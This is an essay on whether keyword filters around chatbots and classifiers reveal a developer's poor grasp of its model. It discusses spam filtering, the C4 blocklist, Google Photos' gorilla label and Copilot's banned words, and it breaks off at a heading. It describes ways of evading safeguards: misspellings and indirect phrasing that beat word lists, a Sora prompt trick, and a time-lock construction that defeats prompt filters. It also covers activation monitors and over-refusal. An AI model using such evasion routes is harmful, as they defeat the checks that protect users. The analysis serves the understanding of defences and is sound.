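# What keyword-based prompt filters reveal about a developer's grasp of model internals

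## Where a control can sit, and the inference in question

A keyword filter is a program that blocks or flags text containing listed words or patterns, without using a model to judge meaning. Email providers relied on such filters long before today's chatbots, and companies that offer chatbots and image generators still use them. Users tend to discover one by accident, when a chatbot rejects a harmless name or when a banned word gets through with two letters swapped. Critics often conclude that the company fell back on a word list because it does not understand, or cannot control, the system it built. If that conclusion is sound, it is useful, because outsiders can easily spot a word list but can rarely inspect what a developer knows about its own model.

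A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. As the network processes text, it computes further numbers called activations. A surface control works on the text going into or coming out of the model, not on its weights or activations. A representation-level control reads or changes the activations, or retrains the weights to change particular internal representations. Ordinary safety training falls between the two because it changes the weights without targeting a particular representation.

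### One request, from the keyboard to the reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog.

The easiest place to stop this request is in front of the model. A program compares the text with a list, finds "poison" and returns a stock refusal. *Denied words*, a help page for a commercial chatbot builder, sets out typical rules: matching ignores capitals and punctuation, partial matches do not count, and the chatbot never sends matching text to the model. Under those rules "POISON!" is blocked, while "poisonous" and "p0ison" pass. So does a user who asks what to leave on the lawn so that next door's dog stops barking for good. A frightened owner whose dog has eaten rat poison gets the stock refusal, which is a false positive, a harmless request that a control blocks. University of Chicago researchers who read more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative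 AI tools found many complaints of this sort, whatever mechanism caused each block. Novelists could not write violence into historical fiction, and artists had prompts blocked over ambiguous words. To write the list, a developer must know how people phrase the unwanted request, but needs no knowledge of the model and no access to anything except the text.

A trained classifier can stand at the same spot. This separate model has learned from examples to sort text into allowed and disallowed, so it may catch the question about the lawn. The developer must decide what counts as disallowed and then collect examples, often many of them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can outperform a model reasoning from a written policy. A classifier also needs access only to the text. Khatri, Prabhu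 and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, call separate guard models the best one can do with black-box access, meaning access to a model's inputs and outputs alone. Classifiers make mistakes too. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a trial of an input classifier called Jev in front of a model that, without it, answered 349 of 520 harmful requests in one test set and 178 of 200 in another. Jev blocked 517 requests in the first set and 181 in the second, but it also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a set designed to catch overcautious systems.

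The next place for a control is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer puts before the user's text ("do not help anyone harm an animal"). A deployer is the company that runs the product, and it may not have made the model. Writing a system prompt takes a clear rule, some trial and error, and the right to insert text, which a deployer normally has. How well the model follows the rule depends on how its maker trained it to follow instructions.

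The model itself may also have a trained refusal, a tendency learned in training to decline certain requests. To produce one, a developer needs the weights, or a provider willing to adjust them, as well as computing time, graded examples and tests of the result. The developer does not need a map of the network's internal workings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques with a large gain on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get around refusals. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, and the newer Astra refused 91.5%.

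While the network works on the dog question, a developer with access to the activations can read those as well. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind. At a chosen layer of the network, each of the *n* tokens in a prompt has a vector of activations, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The probe multiplies each vector by a learned vector *w*, averages the products and adds a constant *b*:

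score = (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n* + *b*

A standard function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the system can intervene if that value exceeds a threshold. To find *w* and *b*, the developer needs prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and the model's activations, which in practice requires having the weights or getting help from someone who does. Running the probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Khatri and colleagues measured under a millisecond for their probe, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical answer.

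Other representation-level controls change the model, whereas a probe only reads it. Concept erasure changes a model or its representations so that a chosen concept can no longer be read out or produced. A circuit breaker is a training method that disrupts the internal representations that lead to harmful outputs. Both methods require access to the weights and some way of finding the relevant representation.

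The last place a control can sit is on the model's answer. A keyword filter works the same way there as on the prompt, except that the system discards text the model has already used computing time to generate. It requires just as little knowledge of the model and access to it, and it can make mistakes. In the *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* experiments, the keyword matcher that counted refusals recorded one when the model had given a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

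Large developers put controls in many of these places at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety document for a family of three models, describes trained refusals with several further layers around them. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to apply a written list of threats, then checks the response and can block it. In two of the three models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers also run while the model writes its answer. If the activation pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

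### Four meanings of "grasp"

A critic who says a developer has no grasp of its model may mean several kinds of understanding, and a developer can have some of these without the others.

One is knowing how the model represents something, such as which activations carry the idea of poisoning and how they lead to an answer. A working probe is weaker evidence of this than it looks, mainly because it learns from labels. Khatri and colleagues could train theirs without anyone explaining what the 4,096 numbers it reads stand for. Its performance also varied. On a score that combines missed cases with false alarms, it reached 99% on one set of prompts, which were plain requests without jailbreaks, but 83% and 84% on two others.

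Changing behaviour reliably is a different skill. Developers train refusals into models without first locating refusal in the network. Researchers can also know something about where a concept is represented and still be unable to keep it out. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, describes research that removes a concept such as violence from a model's internal representations, but adds that people with the skill to fine-tune the model (train it further) can often undo the change.

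Critics may also have in mind the ability to predict side effects, where training looks riskiest compared with a word list. Bengio and colleagues cite models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after other researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Ordinary safety work has milder versions of this problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added training data where earlier models had refused too little or too much. On harmless biology requests, the rate at which the model avoided needless refusal rose from 91.7% in GPT-5.5 to 98.9% in Sol. On the most severe biology requests, the rate of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. That trade-off may well be worthwhile, but a developer that adds one name to a word list avoids it, because the list doesn't change the model's answers to anything else.

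The last meaning of understanding is having the weights and the time to work with them. This stretches the word, but "they can't control their model" easily covers a developer who lacks either. In the Microsoft forum post *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) wanted a blocklist because the supplied filter had missed a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting. Someone who rents a model through a cloud service has few other options, since even expert interpretability researchers would have only text to work on. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer customers, lists Google filters with four adjustable harm categories and an OpenAI toolkit for guardrails whose rules the customer writes.

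### The inference in premises

404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* is a good specimen of the critics' reasoning. Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, refused the prompt "Animal Crossing gameplay" but produced a close copy of the Nintendo game when the reporter asked for "crossing aminal". The article calls refusing prompts that contain certain keywords the simplest and cheapest way to moderate such tools. A real fix, it argues, would mean making the model unlearn the material through expensive retraining, and OpenAI probably couldn't do that because Sora depends on the same material to function. That argument is about the ability to change the model without wrecking it. The broader version, which ends in a claim about understanding, runs roughly like this:

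1. Developers use the deepest control they can operate.
2. This developer used a word list.
3. So deeper controls were unavailable to it.
4. They were unavailable because it did not understand its model.

The opening generalisation is false as it stands, mainly because cost and speed also affect which controls developers choose. In July 2026, OpenAI served Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, but not Luna, the cheapest of the three models. Its system card doesn't explain why, but OpenAI can hardly have lacked the general knowledge to build them. It has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model, so adding them to Luna would have meant extra work. According to the same system card, OpenAI puts its rules on when the model must ask a user for confirmation into the system message, partly so that it can update them rapidly. Google's researchers, who had working probes, also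 considered cost. Checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, according to Kramár and colleagues, so they used the probe for the clear cases and passed only about 8% of exchanges to the larger model. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the larger model alone.

A weaker generalisation is more plausible: developers tend to move a control into the model itself when the matter is important and they have had time. OpenAI released earlier models with extra cautious prompting to keep them from overwriting users' files, but for GPT-5.6 it trained in the behaviour instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar step for users under 18, in which OpenAI built new safety rules into the later stages of training and kept system-level protections as an additional layer. If this is typical, a word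 list added last week is weak evidence of anything, but a developer who has relied on one alone for years is harder to excuse.

The claim that a developer "used a word list" may be wrong, or true but incomplete. From outside, a classifier that fails on scrambled spelling looks just like a list, and 404 Media concedes that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company moderates Sora 2. A list may also be one layer of several. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), for example, names both blocklists from partner organisations and trained classifiers as measures against child sexual abuse material. Layering of this kind is standard advice, so a developer who follows it would use a filter alongside other defences. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors as well as text-level filters, which it treats as one component of a wider defence because obfuscation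 and indirect phrasing often defeat them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates input and output filtering as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though open to some attacks.

A shallow control also does not show that deeper ones were unavailable. Developers can have legal reasons to choose a keyword list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that hard-coding a few people's names may have been the cheapest way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and Chinese rules go further by calling for keyword libraries. A list is also easier to audit. If a company has promised a complainant that its chatbot will never print his name, its lawyers can open the list and find the entry. They cannot check a model's tendency to refuse in the same way, because it is spread over billions of weights, and at best the model will refuse nearly every time.

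Suppose, though, that deeper controls really were out of reach. Deployers without the weights lack the access needed to use them. Companies that do hold the weights may face an obstacle shared by the whole field. Kramár and colleagues turned to monitoring because current training does not make refusals robust enough, and methods for interpreting a model's internals are also limited. If every developer faces the same limits, a filter reflects the state of the art and provides no information about the company that installed it.

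Critics can appeal to a theorem. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. In their construction, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that conceals a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that is much faster than the model cannot solve it in time, and so cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and the researchers grant that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They also remark that filtering makes sense only when a model is too expensive or too complex to retrain, and "too complex" is close to what the critics say. But the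 theorem is about what a filter can achieve, and it holds whether or not the developer understands its model. It is a reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it gives no reason to leave one out.

### How far a word list should move an observer

All these rival explanations can be put on one scale. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that a developer understands its model poorly. An observer starts with some odds on it, sees a word list, and multiplies:

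new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of developers with poor understanding use word lists somewhere, and so do 70% of those with good understanding. The likelihood ratio is 90/70, or about 1.3. An observer who initially put the probability of poor understanding at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would raise it to about 56% (odds of 9 to 7) on seeing a word list. A word list is therefore very weak evidence of poor understanding, even though nearly every developer with poor understanding uses one.

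Now suppose that 30% of developers with poor understanding rely on a word list alone for years, and only 3% of those with good understanding do. This observation is rarer in both groups, but it is much stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the same observer's probability that the developer has poor understanding rises from 50% to about 91%.

| Invented observation | If understanding is poor | If understanding is good | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
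|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word list is present | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% | 24% |
| A word list alone, for years | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| The same, but common among the well informed | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% | 33% |

As the bottom row shows, disputes of this kind usually depend on the share of well-informed developers who would also rely on a word list alone. Cost, law, audit and lack of access all raise that share, and as it rises from 3% to 15%, the evidence loses most of its strength. The 3% figure is plausible only for a company that owns its model's weights and has had time to use them. For a company that rents its chatbot, relying on a word list alone for years may be ordinary.

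The ratio also depends on which meaning of "grasp" the hypothesis uses. If a company relied only on a list for years, that would be fairly strong evidence that it could not reliably change its model's behaviour, or could not afford to try. It would be weaker evidence about whether its researchers knew how the model represents the forbidden thing, since knowing this does not by itself produce a fix.

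It is easy to observe that a keyword filter is present, but harder to establish that a developer relies on it alone. A refusal that appears whenever a prompt contains a certain word, and disappears when a synonym replaces it, suggests a word list or something much like it. If a misspelling of the word gets through, no other layer caught that prompt on that occasion. If misspellings keep getting through for months, that begins to suggest there is no other layer. Source code, or a company's own account of an incident, can settle the matter faster. 404 Media's test of Sora 2, conducted soon after launch, showed a guardrail failing on scrambled names, but it did not establish that the guardrail was a word list or that it was the only one.

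## Email spam filters and web moderation

Email is a good first test of whether using a word list shows poor understanding, because several people who built early spam filters recorded the reasons for their designs. The first products mostly looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", on the theory that only spam contained them. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explains that the theory failed because legitimate mail sometimes contains the same words and spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

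### From word rules to word statistics

By the late 1990s, many commercial products let users write their own rules for filtering junk mail. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) thought this was a poor solution because it assumed that users could write robust rules, and because the rules needed constant repair as junk mail changed. A rule also gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence, which matters because losing a legitimate message is usually much worse than seeing a junk one.

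Suppose a filter puts the probability that a message is junk at *p*, and suppose losing an honest message is *C* times as bad as letting a junk one through. Blocking the message risks a harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and delivering it risks a harm of *p*. Blocking is therefore the better bet when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C*

Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only when the estimated probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%, which treats blocking a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as delivering a junk one. Nobody can tune a plain word rule this way, because it doesn't estimate a probability.

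To get *p*, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which learns from sorted mail how often each word appears in junk and in legitimate messages, then treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. They tested it on 251 messages that had arrived later than the training mail. Their percentages work out to 165 of 175 junk messages caught and 5 of 76 legitimate ones wrongly blocked. They then added about 35 hand-picked phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", many of them from an existing set of rules that the classifier easily outperformed. With the phrases, the filter blocked one fewer legitimate message but caught no more junk. Next they added about 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu, most of which came out of a short brainstorming meeting. With these, the filter caught 172 junk messages and blocked no legitimate ones. It did worse on a week of one user's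 real mail, catching 36 of 45 junk messages and blocking 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with a comment.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing software that looked for individual features of spam before he tried statistics. The rules worked well at first. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they blocked more legitimate mail. When he tried the statistical method, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail.

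Graham could evidently have written the better filter six months earlier, so the premise that developers use the deepest control they can operate does not fit him. He says he doesn't know why he put it off for so long, but guesses that he had become addicted to spotting spam features himself, as if in a contest with the spammers. His story partly supports critics of word lists, because while he was writing rules he knew less about spam than he later learned from his statistics. He had not guessed that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. But the gap was in his knowledge of the mail, and he had no model whose workings he could have misunderstood.

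### The arithmetic of a learned filter

Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones and gave each word a score. Leaving aside some limits at the extremes, the score is

score = *s* / (*s* + 2*h*)

where *s* is the number of times the word occurs per spam message and *h* the number of times per honest message. Doubling *h* tilts the filter against false positives. A word that occurs 50 times in the spam and 100 times in the honest mail has *s* = 0.0125 and *h* = 0.025, so it scores 0.2. Words that occur only in spam score 0.99.

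To combine two words with scores *a* and *b*, Graham, in *Probability*, gives the formula

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

A message with one word scored 0.99 and one scored 0.2 gets a combined score of (0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 0.96. A second word scored 0.2 lowers that to 0.86. Graham's filter calls a message spam at 0.9, so this one gets through. A word list would have blocked it at the first bad word, whatever else it contained. By the cost rule above, a threshold of 0.9 means *C* = 9, which is close to Graham's view that for most users losing honest mail is an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam.

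The formula is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio rule for updating odds. A score of 0.99 is a ratio of 99 to 1, a score of 0.2 is a ratio of 1 to 4, and multiplying them gives odds of 24.75 to 1, or 96%. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) states that the formula assumes words occur independently of one another and a new message is as likely to be spam as not. Words in real sentences are not independent, so the output is not a probability reliable to the second decimal place. The filter still sorts mail well. Over one month around the end of 2002, it missed 4 of about 1,750 spams and blocked three legitimate messages, one of them written entirely in capitals.

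### Why rules survived, and how senders adapted

Graham was surprised to learn that two groups had presented Bayesian spam filters in 1998, and wondered why everyone wasn't already using them until he saw their results. The more effective filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, or about one message a day for someone who received a hundred legitimate messages daily. A developer who fully understood both papers in 1999 could still have sensibly kept using rule-based filters.

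SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, combines the two methods. It began with hand-written rules that each add points to a message or subtract them, and it marks the message as spam if the total is high enough. Graham disliked these scores because nobody, including the filter's developer, knew what they meant. Nobody could say, for example, how many points an email should get for containing the word "sex", whereas Graham could calculate that such an email had a 97% probability of being spam in his own mail. His complaint about this lack of understanding was fair, and probably the best one anyone made against rule-based spam filters. SpamAssassin's developers responded by adding statistics while keeping the rules, and the Apache Software Foundation distributes the program with code that combines word probabilities using naive Bayes.

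Rules were useful in such a mixture. They work on the first day, before there is any sorted mail to train a learned filter. They can also detect features that single words miss, such as an absent recipient address, and Graham planned to feed such features into his own filter as if they were words. He also expected to add a second layer of ad hoc rules to rescue legitimate mail, because false positives were too rare to show a statistical pattern. He thought it just as well that a backup should not rely on the same technology as the main system. In *Stopping Spam*, written a year after his first essay, Graham (2003) still rated Bayesian filtering the best single solution but added that people could combine many of the methods.

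Spammers responded by misspelling words, which beat word lists but did little against filters that kept learning. Once a few messages containing a misspelled word have been marked as spam, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence than the correct spelling, because honest people never write it. The arithmetic above suggests that padding a message with harmless words works better. Graham's filter limits this by counting only the fifteen words with the most extreme scores, so mildly innocent filler is ignored. The padding has to consist of words that are rare in spam and common in the recipient's mail. One spam got past his filter by luck, because it was full of programming terms like "perl" and "python".

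A spammer can test a message against a copy of a fixed filter on their own computer and adjust it until it gets through. By early 2003, a company called Assurance Systems would already run a customer's mailing through SpamAssassin and report whether it would pass. If every recipient's filter is different, the spammer has to send a new test mailing for each adjustment. For this reason, Graham put his hopes in filters that learn from each user's own mail and had little faith in one fixed filter for a whole network.

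### Scunthorpe, and a bad-word list in a training corpus

Websites that moderate what people post have also long used word lists. The best-known failure of these lists is the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. A filter that looks for listed strings anywhere in a text blocks the town's name along with the insult. Filters that replace words automatically make the same error. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* repeats a sentence from an old computer-club archive about Apple's "clbuttic mistake", in which a program replaced the "ass" in "classic" with "butt". A web search for "clbuttic" turned up thousands of pages.

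Whole-word matching avoids blocking "Scunthorpe", but it misses insults joined to other words. Some developers therefore knowingly accept false matches. Darius Kazemi's WordFilter, a word list for programs that generate text, matches parts of words by design, so it rejects "homology" as well as "Scunthorpe". This does little harm in a bot, which can always generate another sentence. Rejecting a sentence matters more when a person wrote it, and IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators, points out that they can use word lists to flag posts for human review instead of restricting them. It also advises caution about unintended consequences in any language.

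No matching rule helps when a harmless text contains a listed word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured how often that happens in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of web pages that Google researchers assembled to train language models, including T5. The Google researchers discarded every page that contained any word on a public list, Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, says it uses the list to filter autocomplete and recommendations, and includes words for things it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at. The list does little harm in autocomplete, because users can still type a missing word, but a discarded page cannot be recovered from the training corpus.

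Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the word list and compared the two versions. The list had removed about 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) and about 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The discarded pages were therefore more than three times as long on average as those kept, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

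The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a small sample of the discarded pages containing "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-sexual or inoffensive. They used a statistical model that assigns each document to its most likely dialect to compare varieties of English.

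| Most likely dialect | Share of documents the list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its label for any single web page is unreliable, and it classifies texts, not their authors. But the gap between 42% and 6% is too wide for such errors to explain. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on blocklist-filtered data to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, although they did not train any models to test this. They recommend against any use of blocklists on web data.

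The people who cleaned C4 were experts in language models, and they applied their word list before T5 existed, so the list is not evidence about their grasp of the model's internals. It does bear on whether they could predict side effects. Reading a word list does not show what it will remove, and the 42% could not be inferred from the overall loss of 8%. Finding it required comparing the corpus with and without the list, which few outsiders could do because regenerating the data cost thousands of dollars.

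### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos is the best-known case of a company putting a word filter around its own model. The app, launched in May 2015, labels pictures so that users can search for them. Within weeks, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised. According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Google's chief social architect, Yonatan Zunger, said the software still needed much work and had also labelled people of all races as dogs.

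Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. Suppressing a label works like a one-word keyword filter on the model's output. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that the label was still missing. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) described a broader test with 44 pictures. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection included all of them. The only primates it could find were lemurs. Apple Photos behaved similarly, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because the app could read the packaging. Apple's search box evidently accepted the word, so any block must have applied to the animal labels.

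Google may have left the model unfixed because it was unable to fix it, too cautious to try a fix in public, or not interested enough. In 2015 it was clearly unable, at least for a time. Two former employees told The New York Times that the training collection had too few photos of Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before launch. At least some of Google's engineers therefore came to know that the cause lay in the data, which they could find without mapping the network.

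By 2023 it was harder to believe that Google simply couldn't tell gorillas from people. The reporters also showed a gorilla to Google Lens, another of the company's image-recognition products. Lens would not name the animal, but its "visual matches" were pictures of other gorillas, so the underlying system could group them correctly. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, thought that Google and Apple might well be able to tell primates from people by then but were unwilling to risk another error. Google said that the benefit of the labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. A company would rather say that than admit it can't fix the problem, but Google's treatment of dogs supports its explanation. Zunger admitted that the app had confused people with dogs as well, yet Google did not block dog searches. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* gives "dog" as an example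 of a search that worked while gorillas were missing from the results. Many people search for their dogs, and mistaking a person for a dog is rude but does not repeat a centuries-old racist insult.

The spam-filtering rule that weighs errors by their harm supports the same point. Let *p* be the probability that a picture shows a gorilla, and let *C* be how many times worse it is to call a person a gorilla than to leave a gorilla unlabeled. If *C* is a million, the app should show the label only when *p* is above 0.999999, and few classifiers produce probabilities reliable to six decimal places. Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that the service has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. If a trillion of those files were pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still label a thousand of them as gorillas.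 Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended removing the label "at least for a while" on similar grounds, arguing that people seldom need it and that a single mistake can do great social damage.

The missing label still reflects some inability, because Google could not promise an error rate of practically zero. Google also had reasons for caution beyond public relations. A former employee told The New York Times that, years after 2015, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that the company hurried to fix it before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes further failures at Apple and Google, and quotes a Google spokesperson saying that even an accurate model may learn or amplify biases in its data. But no developer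 of image classifiers could have promised an error rate near zero, so the missing label is little evidence that Google was worse informed than the rest. Apple seems to have made the same choice as Google, while Amazon let its photo search return a range of primates for "gorilla".

Evidence from after 2023 is thinner. Google has since changed the underlying technology. In *Ask Photos*, Selier (2024) announced a search feature built on Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. According to the Museum of Failure's undated page, the gorilla block was still in place nearly a decade later. In June 2026, Shah reported complaints that Ask Photos often struggled to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo, but the same users also complained that it failed at many kinds of simple searches, so the old block may not be the cause.

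A newer block in the same app is easier to interpret. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) relays a user's report that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the pictures the user wanted. That pattern points to a word list rather than a failure to recognise cannabis, since the model found the pictures when the user typed a different word. Android Authority suspects Gemini's safety filters, but notes that they would not explain why the older search, which doesn't use Gemini, also failed. Google had not yet replied to its questions.

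### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Graham's spam filter judged messages that strangers wrote, so it could not be a sign that he had lost control of something he had made. Google, however, built the classifier that produced the gorilla label, chose the pictures it learned from and could retrain it. When a company puts a word list around its own model, as Google did here and GitHub did with its coding assistant Copilot, it is fair to ask why it didn't change the model instead.

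The comparison is stronger for what users type into a chatbot. Some users try to get past the controls, as spammers do, and this is easier for them than for the spammers Graham hoped to frustrate. His ideal filter differed from one mailbox to the next, whereas a chatbot's filter is usually the same for everyone, and anyone can test a new wording by typing it in. A fixed word list should therefore become ineffective, much as the early lists of spam words did.

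A list that hides a model's own mistakes can last much longer, because nobody is trying to evade it with altered spellings such as "g0rilla". But once Google removed the label, the embarrassing error could not recur in the app, and the company no longer faced most of the pressure to show that it had repaired the model. Google says it has since improved its technology with more diverse sets of images, but The New York Times observed in 2023 that it had never let users judge the result.

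## Blocked words in GitHub Copilot and blocked names in ChatGPT

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released Copilot in 2021. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and it came with a list of words that made it stop making suggestions. OpenAI built the underlying language model and GitHub only deployed it, so the question of why GitHub didn't simply change the model has less force than it had for Google and the missing gorillas.

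### A list of 1,170 hashes

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list of blocked words inside Copilot. GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a value computed from the word that is hard to reverse. Hashing hides ordinary words badly because anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list. According to TechRecipe, the researchers recovered 1,168 of the 1,170 entries. They published the words in ROT13, a code that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, to keep them out of searches.

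NYU's *Banned* explains that Copilot would neither respond to text containing a listed word nor produce one itself. Many entries were offensive terms, but others were words a programmer might routinely need, such as "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "race". The list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal", "socialist", "immigration" and "freedom".

Dolan-Gavitt called this "really just a list of bad words" and not a very sophisticated approach. He doubted that regulation was the reason, except perhaps a wish to avoid it. He guessed that, altruism aside, no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone wrong. He is an outsider, but the blocked words fit his explanation. Filtering insults wouldn't require blocking "liberal", but a company worried about screenshots might block any word that could start a political argument. Withholding a suggestion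 also does little harm in Copilot, because the programmer can type the line instead.

### The Quake function, and what GitHub had measured

One entry, "q rsqrt", was unrelated to offensive language. It evidently refers to Q_rsqrt, a function in the 1999 game *Quake III Arena* that quickly calculates one divided by the square root of a number and is well known to programmers. Soon after Copilot's release, users found that it had memorized the function and would complete it. Copyright complaints followed, according to TechRecipe. GitHub apparently added the entry in response, though this is inferred from the order of events and how odd the entry is.

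GitHub had already studied the problem, although someone who saw only the list would think Copilot had surprised the company. On 30 June 2021, it published an engineer's investigation of how often Copilot "recited" code from its training data (GitHub, 2021).

The engineer used records from an internal trial in which nearly 300 employees used Copilot. Up to 7 May 2021, it had made 453,780 suggestions in Python over 396 "user weeks" (calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python code). A program searched for passages that matched the training code for at least 60 "words" in a row, counting brackets and punctuation as words but not spaces or line breaks. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines.

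That search left 473 suggestions, which the engineer sorted by hand. Removing near-duplicates reduced them to 185. Of these, 144 were long repetitive sequences, standard inventories such as the prime numbers, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. The engineer counted the remaining 41 as recitations, about one for every 11,000 suggestions. GitHub put the rate at one per ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks.

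All 41 recited passages in the study appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited at the top of a file, where it had little context. In one case it suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard legal text that had appeared more than 700,000 times during its training.

The trial covered only Python and only GitHub and Microsoft staff, and the Quake function is written in C. GitHub had therefore measured Copilot's general tendency to recite code, but not its recitation of this function. A reader of the study could still have predicted that Copilot would recite a function so famous and so widely copied. GitHub gained this knowledge of the model's behaviour without looking at any activations.

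The study led to better surface controls than a word list. GitHub planned to build the study's search into Copilot, so that programmers could see where a recited passage came from and either credit the source or not use the passage. GitHub expected the initial version to flag a little over one suggestion per user per week, of which only about 17% would be genuine recitations. Copilot had also begun to require a minimum amount of text in a file before it suggested anything, which would have prevented some of the 41 cases. GitHub later offered a setting that suppresses suggestions matching public code.

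Neither the blocklist entry "q rsqrt" nor a search for matching passages changes the model. The entry depends on the function's name, so it misses the same code under another name, while the search compares the code itself. The entry looks like a stopgap for one embarrassing case while GitHub worked on the general problem.

Copilot recited only passages that appeared many times in its training data, so an obvious way to go deeper than a filter was to remove the duplicates and retrain the model. The model was OpenAI's, and how much say GitHub had over its training is not public. GitHub did have better access than most deployers, because it could search the training code, and it promised to keep working on lowering the rate of recitation.

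### The trouble with "gender"

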